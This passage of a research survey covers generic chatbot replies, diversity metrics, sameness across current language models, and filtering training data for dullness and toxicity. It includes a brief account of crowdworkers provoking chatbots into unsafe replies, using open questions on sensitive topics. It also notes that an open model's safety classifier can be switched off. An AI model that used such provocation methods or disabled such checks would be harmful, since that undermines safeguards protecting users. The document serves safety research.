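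Jiang and de Rijke added over-confidence as a fourth cause. When they plotted a model's predictions for a sample message, the probability of the top word tended to rise as the reply went on. Each safe word made the next safe word more likely, and the message had less and less influence. They suggested penalising confident predictions during training, but they had plotted only a couple of examples and had not tested the penalty on dull replies. These causes can operate together, and most of them would remain even if the corpus contained fewer dull replies.

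### Scoring replies by how much they depend on the message

Li and colleagues kept the trained model but changed how it chose a reply. Instead of picking the reply $T$ with the highest probability given the context $S$, they subtracted a penalty for replies that are probable whatever the context:

$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is 1, the score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply becomes when the model is given the context, which is a form of mutual information. The table compares three invented candidates, using natural logarithms.

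| Reply | $p(T \mid S)$ | $p(T)$ | Ratio | Score ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| A specific reply | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 400 | 5.99 |
| A garbled reply | 0.00002 | 0.00000001 | 2,000 | 7.60 |

"I don't know" is five times as likely as the specific reply after this message. But it is almost as likely after any other message, so its score is close to zero. The specific reply is 400 times as likely after this message as in general, so its score is much higher. In this example, the specific reply overtakes "I don't know" once $\lambda$ passes about 0.22.

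The garbled reply shows the method's main problem. A string of words that nobody would write has a tiny $p(T)$, so subtracting $\log p(T)$ adds a lot to its score. Li and colleagues got ungrammatical output this way, so they applied the penalty mainly to the first few words, which have the most influence on the rest of the reply.

They also used a second form of the score. By Bayes' rule, ranking replies by the formula above is the same as ranking them by

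$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

The new term is the probability of the message given the reply. A reply that mentions Roger Federer makes the message easy to guess, while "I don't know" gives almost no clue to it. This version needs a list of candidate replies to rank and a second model trained to predict messages from replies. Jiang and de Rijke point out that Li and colleagues kept 200 candidates during the search, which made it much slower, and that the model does not learn $\lambda$ from the data.

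Both versions produced more varied replies without any change to the corpus. The original model must therefore have already given some probability to more specific replies, but the usual search did not select them.

### Measuring variety

Li and colleagues also introduced Distinct-n, which became the standard automatic measure of dull replies. It divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies by the total number of n-word sequences. Ten copies of "I don't know" contain 30 words, only three of them different, so Distinct-1 is 3/30, or 0.1. They contain 20 two-word sequences, two of them different, so Distinct-2 is also 0.1. A single copy would score 1 on both measures, and a hundred copies 0.01.

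Distinct-1, the ratio of different words to all words, falls as a sample grows, even if the writing stays equally varied, because every word adds to the total but only words not already used add to the count of different words. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) describes this pattern in very large text collections, where the number of different words grows roughly as $\alpha L^{\beta}$, with $L$ the length of the text and $\beta$ less than 1. Distinct-1 therefore falls roughly as $\alpha L^{\beta-1}$. If $\beta$ were 0.7, a text ten times as long would score about half as much. Csaky and colleagues saw the same decline in replies written by people and advise comparing Distinct scores only on the same test data.

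Even that precaution isn't enough if one model writes longer replies. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, took sets of 2,000 film-subtitle sentences and found that the Distinct score dropped sharply as the sentences got longer. It also dropped when they drew words at random from a fixed distribution, where the underlying variety could not have changed. A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's score just by making its replies shorter. Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier when they used this ratio to study children's speech and found that children who talked more scored lower.

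One correction is to cut the text into segments of equal length and average their scores. Liu and colleagues proposed another, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words, $N$, by the number one would expect from drawing $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Liu and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,522 in their experiments. Thirty words drawn at random from it would almost never include a repeat, so ten copies of "I don't know" still score 0.1 under EAD. But 30,000 random words would contain only about 19,100 different words on average, so for a text of that length, EAD divides the number of different words by 19,100, while Distinct divides it by 30,000.

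Liu and colleagues tested Distinct and EAD on the output of ten dialogue methods. On DailyDialog, the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity was 0.42 for Distinct and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles the gap was smaller, with 0.62 for Distinct and 0.65 for EAD, and ten methods are too few to establish that EAD is better. EAD's correction for length is only approximate, because it assumes that all words are equally likely. Liu and colleagues found that EAD fell for longer texts on Twitter, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it as independent of length.

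Counting words also misses meaning. "Sorry, but I don't agree" and "I think you are wrong about that" share hardly any words but make the same point. Stasaski and Hearst report that the word-counting measure Distinct had a correlation of 0.89 with a model setting that controlled the variety of replies. For sets of replies written by people, which all varied in wording but only sometimes in meaning, its correlation with the intended diversity fell to 0.34.

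Their own measure uses a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another, implies it or does neither. Each contradiction between two replies adds 1 to the score, each implication subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing. A version weighted by the classifier's confidence scored 0.62 on the human-written sets, about the same as human judges (0.63), but 0.44 on the other sets, well below Distinct. A common alternative is to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the lists are. One such measure scored 0.59 on the human-written sets and 0.80 on the others.

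Neither kind of measure can replace judging how specific a reply is. "I love it" and "I hate it" look diverse because they contradict each other, but both would fit a conversation about almost anything.

### Sameness in current models

Since 2025, research has concentrated on how similar a model's answers are when it receives the same prompt many times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as asking for a slogan or a story. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, with a score of 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and between 0.1 and 0.2 for unrelated answers. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly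 as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues sampled words in proportion to the models' probabilities, leaving out only the least likely ones, so the models did not simply produce the most probable answer. With a sampling method designed for variety, 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute what these figures mean. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of the original models' answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study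 exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

They also re-examined the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers seemed to form two clusters, "river" and "weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. One metaphor still dominated, so the result gives little reassurance about variety. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study had a set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the comparison with unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched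 baseline.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured sameness without embeddings. He asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each, and counted exact matches. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. One-word answers are a narrow kind of conversation, but "oak" was just as dominant when the models could reply at any length. These results, together with the effect that survived Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter test, make it hard to dismiss the sameness as a quirk of measurement.

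### Where the variety goes

Olmo 3's developers released copies from each stage of training, so researchers can use them to find out when models lose variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 of its 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity.

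| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two main versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same kinds of training on different data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, which may be why Think lost more variety at that stage. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety.

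After post-training, Think's stories varied more in wording but less in meaning. On story prompts, its EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

Some of the loss in diversity is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect on tasks with checkable answers by looking only at the correct ones. Among these, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories also became more alike after post-training, but another language model judged those from both post-trained versions better than the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time.

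Part of the explanation is that training on rewards can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. Developers usually reward good replies while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the standard result for the ideal outcome, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Here $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that reply becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta$ is 10, and 148 times as likely when $\beta$ is 50.

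A user might still get something different by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write, for example, as a poet who avoids clichés spread its answers over a wider range of embeddings. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. But the only such change they tested was removing written reasoning, so the two findings are compatible.

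Dierking and colleagues examined whether post-training can damage this ability to change course. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the request. Further training on recognising the two sides restored much of this ability and left most of the preference in place. Because the fine-tuning was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows what such training can do, but not how much of it current assistants have undergone.

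### How far this is the same fault

Parikh links the sameness of today's model replies to the older problem of generic replies. In both cases, a prompt has many good answers, but the model gives very few of them.

An answer like "Time is a river," though, responds to the request for a metaphor about time and would fit few other conversations. Li and colleagues' score would do little to discourage it, since the sentence is far more probable after that request than in general. A filter that removes replies like "I don't know" from the training data would also keep it.

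Generic replies in earlier dialogue models and repetition in current models have only partly the same causes. Earlier models favoured "I don't know" because it was common in the corpus and the search picked the most probable reply. Current models repeat themselves even when they sample, and word frequency explains little of what they choose. In Parikh's census, the models' most popular answer had the highest word frequency of all their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. Among models with published intermediate stages, he found that fine-tuning did the most to move answers towards the shared choice. The largest losses in Olmo 3 also occurred at that stage.

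These recent studies all compare answers to the same prompt. They don't measure how often a current assistant gives a reply that would fit any conversation, and a model could improve on one fault while getting worse on the other.

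## Filtering out dull replies

If a model learns to answer "I don't know" from its training data, an obvious remedy is to remove such replies. To find them in a large corpus, researchers have looked for signs of dullness that a program can detect without human labels. Filtering assumes that dull examples make models dull, that a program can find those examples, and that enough good ones remain afterwards, but experiments only partly support each assumption.

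### Entropy as a sign of dullness

Csaky and colleagues used their entropy measure to decide which exchanges to remove. A reply that follows four different messages equally often scores 2 bits, while one that always follows the same message scores 0. The score also depends on how evenly the reply is spread across messages, so a reply that follows one message 97 times and three others once each scores only about 0.24 bits.

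The same calculation can be applied to messages, using the spread of replies each one draws. "What did you do today?" has high entropy because it draws many different answers, while "What color is the sky?" draws few. The researchers therefore compared three filters. The reply filter removes exchanges whose reply follows too wide a spread of messages, the message filter removes those whose message draws too wide a spread of replies, and the two-sided filter removes everything either would remove.

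In DailyDialog, the message with the highest entropy was "yes", which appeared 173 times and scored 7.06 bits. "Thank you", "why?", "here you are" and "ok" came next. The researchers set a low threshold of 1 bit for this corpus, so the filter removes even a reply that appears three times, after three different messages, because it scores 1.58 bits.

Exact matching treats "Hi Craig! How are you?" and "Hi Peter! How are you?" as unrelated, and each may be too rare to have high entropy. The researchers therefore also grouped utterances with similar embeddings and measured the entropy of each group. For the embeddings, they tried a weighted average of word vectors and a sentence-level method called Sent2vec. The groups were imperfect. One consisted mostly of variants of "here you are" but also contained "you are late" and "you are kidding". Each method also produced one group of more than 5,000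 unrelated utterances, which the researchers left in the corpus.

### Results on 17 measures

Csaky and colleagues trained the same type of model on each version of DailyDialog and scored its replies on 17 automatic measures, including length, variety of wording, and similarity to the recorded reply. The reply filter with exact matching did best. It removed 7% of the exchanges, and the model trained on the remaining data did better than the one trained on unfiltered data on 16 measures. Average reply length rose from 8.6 to 10.9 words, and the replies became more similar to human-written ones.

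The exception was Distinct-1, which fell from 0.029 to 0.027, perhaps only because the replies were longer. The message filter did worse than no filter on 11 measures. Grouping by Sent2vec helped less than exact matching, and grouping by averaged word vectors mostly made the model worse.

The researchers then tried exact matching on film dialogue from the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus and on 220,000 Twitter examples. They changed the threshold to 4 bits for the films and 0.5 for Twitter, aiming to remove a similar share of each corpus. The table gives Distinct-2 for each corpus.

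| Corpus | Removed by reply filter | Removed by two-sided filter | No filter | Reply filter | Two-sided filter | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 7.0% | 12.2% | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.362 |
| Cornell films | 7.4% | 14.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0032 | 0.0077 | 0.31 |
| Twitter | 1.8% | 10.0% | 0.0062 | 0.0046 | 0.0034 | 0.53 |

On film dialogue, the two-sided filter raised the score nearly eightfold, but human replies still scored 40 times higher than that. On Twitter, both filters lowered the score. The reply filter also lengthened the model's tweets from an average of 21 words to 29, compared with 14 for people's tweets. Other measures improved on these two corpora, but some of them are hard to trust because, on Twitter, replies picked at random from the training data scored better than every model on several measures of how well a reply fits.

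Csaky and colleagues left human evaluation to later work. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Data Manipulation*, retested the weaker, group-based version of the filter on a smaller model. Distinct-1 fell from 0.90% to 0.65% on DailyDialog and from 0.57% to 0.47% on subtitles. Three graduate students preferred replies from Cai and colleagues' own method to those from the unfiltered model by 45% to 13%, and to those from the filtered model by 41% to 12%. Because these margins are similar, filtering probably made little difference, although the students never compared the filtered and unfiltered models directly.

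### Filtering for coherence

Some exchanges are bad because the reply is unrelated to the message. Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to judge whether pairs of consecutive subtitle lines were acceptable as dialogue in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*. Only about half were acceptable, and more than a quarter were clearly unacceptable.

A simple way to filter out dull replies is to test whether the message and the reply are about the same thing. Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018), in *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, averaged the embeddings of the words in each, leaving out very common words, and measured how similar the two averages were. They kept only pairs that scored at least 0.68. Only about one pair in 40 is that similar, according to the curve they fitted to the scores,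 but they had 65 million pairs to choose from.

Xu and colleagues then trained one model on 2 million of the coherent pairs and another on 2 million unfiltered ones. On unfiltered test conversations, filtering the training data raised Distinct-2 from 14.2% to 41.8% and the share of different sentences among the replies from 25.6% to 92.7%. Re-ranking the unfiltered model's candidate replies by mutual information raised these figures only to 14.6% and 28.2%. The researchers did not ask people to judge the replies.

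High similarity doesn't guarantee a good reply. Many of the highest-scoring pairs just repeat a word, as in "You're so selfish, Catherine" and "You've always been selfish". "It's all water under the bridge" scored below 0.4 as a reply to "I've totally let it go", although it fits well. Csaky and colleagues also objected that many adequate replies do not resemble the message.

Akama and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by adding a score for connectivity. Some phrases in a message tend to go with particular phrases in the reply, such as "why" with "because". For a message $x$ and reply $y$, the score is

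$$S_C(x,y) = \sum_{(f,e)} \max(\text{nPMI}(f,e),0)\cdot\frac{|f|}{|x|}\cdot\frac{|e|}{|y|}$$

Here $f$ is a phrase in the message, $e$ is a linked phrase in the reply, and the bars denote length in words. Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) is high when two phrases occur together much more often than they would by chance. The two fractions give more weight to phrases that make up most of the message and the reply.

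The researchers divided the connectivity score and a similarity score by their respective averages across the corpus, then added the results. "But what do you want me to do?" followed by "We want you to kick her off the team" scored 10.2 for connectivity and 1.5 for similarity. "He told me so" followed by "Oh, he did, huh?" scored 2.2 for connectivity and 0 for similarity, but people rated it 4.8 out of 5.

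Akama and colleagues compared their filter with the entropy filters by training models on subtitles and asking crowdworkers to rate replies to 100 messages. The table shows the share of replies with an average rating of at least 3 out of 5.

| Training data | English, about half removed | Japanese, about a tenth removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 62% | 61% |
| Entropy, message filter | 75% | 63% |
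| Entropy, reply filter | 35% | 66% |
| Connectivity and similarity | 85% | 73% |

The reply filter, which had done best on DailyDialog, did much worse than no filter on the English subtitles. Its replies averaged 18 words, twice the human average, and some rambled, such as "I'll be back in a few days, then I'll be back." The filter removed more of the data than Csaky and colleagues ever had, which was at most about 14%, and it probably removed most short replies, including good ones. In Japanese, where the cut was closer to theirs, the reply filter gained five percentage points, but with so few test messages that could be chance.

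### Counting dull replies less

Reweighting keeps every example but gives some of them less influence on training. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the usual loss for a reply $y$ to a message $x$, and $w$ is the weight of that example, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum w(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y)}{\sum w(y \mid x)}$$

In *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, Lison and Bibauw (2017) trained a separate network to set the weights. It learned from 95,624 subtitle exchanges in which the speaker changed and nobody mentioned a character's name. They then used the weights to train a model that picks replies from a list. Its success rate at finding the real reply among ten candidates rose from 44% to 47% on film dialogue and from 52% to 56% on plays. Human ratings of its replies rose only from 2.97 to 3.04 out of 5, which was not statistically significant.

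Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, used a simpler rule on 7 million Chinese exchanges. They gave less weight to replies that recurred in the corpus and to those much shorter or longer than average. For example, among the replies to "It's pretty good to be single", "I think so" appeared 30 times and got a weight of 0.15, while a longer reply from someone who had been single for 23 years appeared once and got a weight of 1.

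Annotators accepted 55% of the reweighted model's replies, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. The reply "I don't know, either" appeared 847 times in 100,000 replies, down from 3,296. Most of the gain in acceptance came from the length rule, which raised it to 51% by itself. The frequency rule alone left acceptance at 42%, because only about 0.5% of the replies in the corpus appeared more than three times.

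Cai and colleagues combined learned weights with new examples, made by swapping words or by translating sentences into another language and back. The new examples mattered more, since removing them lowered Distinct-1 on DailyDialog from 2.05% to 1.15%, while removing the weights lowered it to 1.82%.

### Do dull examples make models dull?

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) tested filtering most directly in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*. They trained a model on 45.2 million subtitle exchanges, collected its most common replies, and removed the training examples closest to them. They then trained a new model on what was left and repeated the process until 22.8 million examples remained.

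The original model answered "I don't know what you are talking about" to 14.6% of messages. After one round of removing dull examples, the most common reply was "I'm not in the mood", at 5.4%. After two rounds it was "I'm not an idiot" (4.1%), and after three it was "I'm not from around here" (3.0%). Human judges preferred the model from the first round of removal to the original by 62% to 38%. Removing dull examples therefore helped, but a different stock phrase became the most common reply each time, as one would expect if the problem lies partly in picking the most probable reply.

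The coherence experiments suggest another cause of dull replies in the training data. Xu and colleagues' filtered corpus was only slightly more varied than the unfiltered one, with a Distinct-2 of 62.9% against 57.9%, yet the model trained on it gave far more varied replies. In Akama and colleagues' corpus, the half they kept and the half they removed were almost equally varied. One plausible explanation is that unrelated replies teach a model to ignore the message and give replies that suit any message. If so, removing mismatched pairs can reduce dullness even when the replies in those pairs are not dull.

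### Does entropy find the dull examples?

Most of the utterances with the highest entropy are ones a person would also call generic. The measure is much less reliable for rare utterances because it depends on repetition. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, identified a similar weakness in methods that penalise a model for giving frequent replies. These methods miss rare generic replies and can encourage rare, meaningless ones.

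Another approach uses a sentence's wording to predict how specific it is. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) compared this with simply removing replies of fewer than five words. Each method discarded about half of a subtitle corpus, and filtering by predicted specificity led to better and more informative replies. Such a predictor can score a sentence that appears only once, but it has to be trained to recognize specificity.

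### What filtering throws away

Large corpora can lose many examples without obvious harm. Liu and colleagues kept one randomly chosen reply for each message, and annotators accepted 42% of the resulting model's replies, the same as before. But filters can remove good material. People had rated 77 subtitle pairs at least 4 out of 5, and Akama and colleagues' filter placed 27 of them in the half to be discarded. Losing good pairs matters less for a project with 79 million pairs than for one with DailyDialog's 71,517 training examples.

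A strict entropy filter systematically removes ordinary courtesies that make a conversation sound natural. The high-entropy utterances in DailyDialog, for example, include "thank you", "may I help you?" and "here you are".

Filtering also removes honest admissions of ignorance. In the repeated-removal experiment, Li and colleagues asked their models, "Do you have any idea what caused the explosion?" The original model replied that it had no idea. A model from a late round of removal replied, "The explosion was caused by a meteor disturbance." The second reply is more specific, but the model had no information about any explosion.

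Li and colleagues argued that a good chatbot should be able to give either kind of reply, so they trained a selector to choose among the eight models for each message. It chose the unfiltered model for 16% of messages, often ones that were vague or contained unfamiliar words. Judges preferred the selector's choices to the unfiltered model's replies by 64% to 28%. For the explosion question, however, it chose the meteor reply. Its training had rewarded replies that could pass as human, whether or not they were true.

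### Diversity in current training data

Entropy filtering would remove little from the data used to fine-tune a current assistant. The replies in that data are often several paragraphs long and seldom recur word for word, so nearly all of them would score 0. Recent work focuses more on examples that express the same idea in different words, especially when a model wrote them. Later models trained on increasingly uniform text may produce even more uniform output.

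Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a measure of this kind of redundancy. Like the group-based entropy filter, it needs no human labels and represents each example as an embedding, which can be pictured as a point in space. In its main form, it joins all the points with the shortest possible network of links and adds up the squared lengths $w$ of those links:

$$\text{PLDiv} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{links}} w^2$$

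The score for three examples joined by links of length 0.2 and 0.6 is (0.04 + 0.36)/4, or 0.1. Replacing a distinctive example with a near-copy of another usually shortens the links and lowers the score. Ba and colleagues tested this by gradually replacing instructions in a fixed-size set with near-duplicates, and report that the score tracked the loss of diversity.

PLDiv does not measure genericness in the older sense. An exact copy adds a link of length 0, so a thousand extra copies of "I don't know" would leave the score unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on how many different messages a reply could answer, which entropy is meant to measure. Ba and colleagues suggest using PLDiv to build datasets and monitor machine-written text, but their experiments test how well it measures diversity, not whether training on higher-scoring data makes a model's replies more varied.

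## Filtering out toxic replies

Filters for dull replies mostly rely on indirect signs, such as how often a reply recurs. A filter for toxic replies can use more direct evidence, because people have labelled millions of comments as toxic or harmless. But its mistakes matter more, because a model trained on a few leftover insults may still insult people, and a filter that wrongly flags a dialect as abusive removes that dialect's speakers from the corpus.

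### Kinds of filter

The crudest filter deletes every text that contains a word on a list. The developers of C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, filtered it this way. A word list removes harmless uses of the listed words and misses insults that use only ordinary words, as nearly all of DialoGPT's offensive replies in ToxiChat do. Banning words while a model is writing has the same weakness. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu and colleagues tested two lists of banned words on BlenderBot. A classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies to Reddit threads with no words banned, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other.

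According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers clean their pre-training data with simple rules that exclude certain web addresses or explicit profanity, but these rules remove only a small amount of harmful text.

A classifier can detect some insults that contain no listed word. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, 8,000 offensive messages written for dialogue research, and 16,000 examples from an exercise in which crowdworkers tried to fool an earlier classifier. Like Perspective, it classified each message separately.

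To train a classifier that uses earlier turns as well as the last message, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. The workers held 5,784 conversations and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. They succeeded more often after the researchers suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing. On held-out conversations from this set, the earlier classifier had an F1 score of 60.7 out of 100 for unsafe messages. Training on the new conversations raised the score to 78.3 with only the last message as input, and adding the earlier turns raised it to 80.8, so most of the improvement came from better examples rather than context.

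Some recent filters use language models as judges. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had a GPT-4 model rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (harmful) and briefly justify each rating. They then scored the rest of their corpus with two smaller models and kept the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible, though this also increases false alarms.

A developer can also delete every post by people who often post abuse. This may remove remarks too subtle for the classifier to catch, but it also removes their harmless posts and leaves in insults from people who are usually polite.

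### Comparing the remedies on BlenderBot

Xu and colleagues compared these filters with several other remedies, using the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot as their starting point.

They measured safety with an existing classifier, which scored the models' replies to 2,000 Reddit threads, and with human judges, who assessed the most promising models' replies to 180 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. To measure engagingness, they had crowdworkers read one conversation with a modified model and one with the original, then choose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

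#### Why clean fine-tuning data is not enough

Cleaning only the fine-tuning data would take much less work than cleaning the 1.5 billion Reddit comments used for pre-training. BlenderBot's fine-tuning data was already fairly clean. The classifier flagged 3.9% of human messages in one of the crowdworker corpora, compared with 16.5% on Reddit. Fine-tuning on this data reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit threads from 19.3% to 10.0%.

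Under provocation, however, it did not help. People judged 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% for the model before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, where the model learned offensive language that it can still produce.

#### Filtering the pre-training data

They therefore applied two filters to the Reddit comments. The utterance filter removed an example if the classifier flagged either the reply or its context. The author filter removed every post by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. The researchers had to train a new model from scratch for each version of the corpus, so they used models with 400 million parameters. The table shows how often the classifier flagged replies to Reddit threads. It also includes a corpus in which they replaced some of the flagged replies with a change of subject.

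| Pre-training data | Share of examples kept | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 15.9% | not reported |
| Author filter | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Utterance filter | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Some flagged replies replaced | not reported | 0.05% | 13.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the utterance filter worked much better than the author filter and kept more than twice as much data. Xu and colleagues concluded that many people who are not usually toxic sometimes write toxic comments, and that these comments are enough to affect the model. Filtering did not make the models worse at predicting crowdworkers' conversations. Their perplexity was 17.2 with either filter and 17.3 without one.

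After fine-tuning, the two filters gave almost the same result. There is no figure for an unfiltered small model after the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much either filter still helped. People did not rate how safe the filtered models were under provocation or how engaging they were. The only evidence on their conversation quality is an automatic measure of word overlap with human replies, on which they scored about the same as the unfiltered model.

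#### Replacing the flagged replies

A filtered corpus contains few examples of how to answer abuse. Xu and colleagues expected this to be a problem because users are often aggressive towards chatbots, which tend to copy or agree with what users write. They proposed "baked-in" safety, which keeps offensive messages in the training data but replaces each reply with either a canned apology or a suggestion to talk about a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087. When a user wrote "Women belong in the home", the original BlenderBot answered "They sure do", while a retrained version suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus.

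In the small model, replacing half of the flagged replies and deleting the rest almost eliminated offensive output. But the model changed the subject so often that it was a poor conversation partner, and ordinary fine-tuning then raised the share of its replies that were flagged to 13.2%. Including enough changes of subject in the fine-tuning data too reduced that share to 0.2%.

For the full-sized model, adding the replacements during fine-tuning alone gave better results under provocation than training a new model with them from the start. This complicates the explanation based on what the model retains from pre-training. Clean fine-tuning data may fail partly because it contains no examples of a good response to abuse.

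#### Control tokens

Xu and colleagues also tried control tokens. They used a classifier to label each training reply as safe or unsafe, and the model learned which kind of reply went with each label. They could then request safe replies by always supplying the "safe" label. For a small model trained this way from scratch, the classifier flagged 6.1% of replies generated with the "safe" label and 74.4% of those generated with "unsafe", compared with 16.1% for a model without labels. Style labels had similar effects, with 3.8% of replies flagged for "calm" and 81.4% for "hostile". When the models were provoked, however, people found 60.0% of the calm model's replies acceptable, slightly fewer than the 62.2% for the same kind of model with no style requested.

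The table shows the results for the full-sized model. In the last column, 50% would mean that people liked the modified and original models equally.

| Remedy | Flagged replies to Reddit | Acceptable under provocation | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 55.0% | n/a |
| "Safe" control token | 8.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Control token for few gendered words | 5.3% | 55.6% | 50% |
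| Baked-in apology | 1.8% | not tested | 40% |
| Baked-in change of subject, fine-tuning only | 0.9% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Baked-in change of subject, from the start | 0.1% | 68.3% | 45% |
| Separate safety classifier | not tested | 87.2% | 45% |
| Separate classifier trained on provocations | not tested | 94.4% | 47% |

Among these remedies, only the apology made the model significantly less engaging. But the ratings came from friendly conversations, in which the models trained to change the subject did so in at most 0.5% of their replies. When the fine-tuned version answered Reddit threads, it changed the subject 66% of the time. The ratings therefore don't show what people think of a chatbot that often changes the subject.

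The safest systems left BlenderBot as it was and added a separate classifier to check both the user's message and the reply. If the classifier flagged either one, the system changed the subject. The check needs extra computing power, and anyone who obtains an open model can switch it off. Even so, the best version in the table gave unacceptable replies to 5.6% of provocations, compared with 24.4% for the best baked-in model there.

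### What a filter costs

Removing toxic text can affect abilities unrelated to toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, code and academic papers. In some versions, they removed every document whose Perspective score was above a cut-off. They then measured the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts, and how well the models detected toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

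| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, scores above 0.7 removed | 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Pile, scores above 0.5 removed | 80.7% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Pile, scores above 0.3 removed | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Pile, word list | 70.7% | −28.0% | −1.6% |
| C4, scores above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| C4, scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
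| C4, least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

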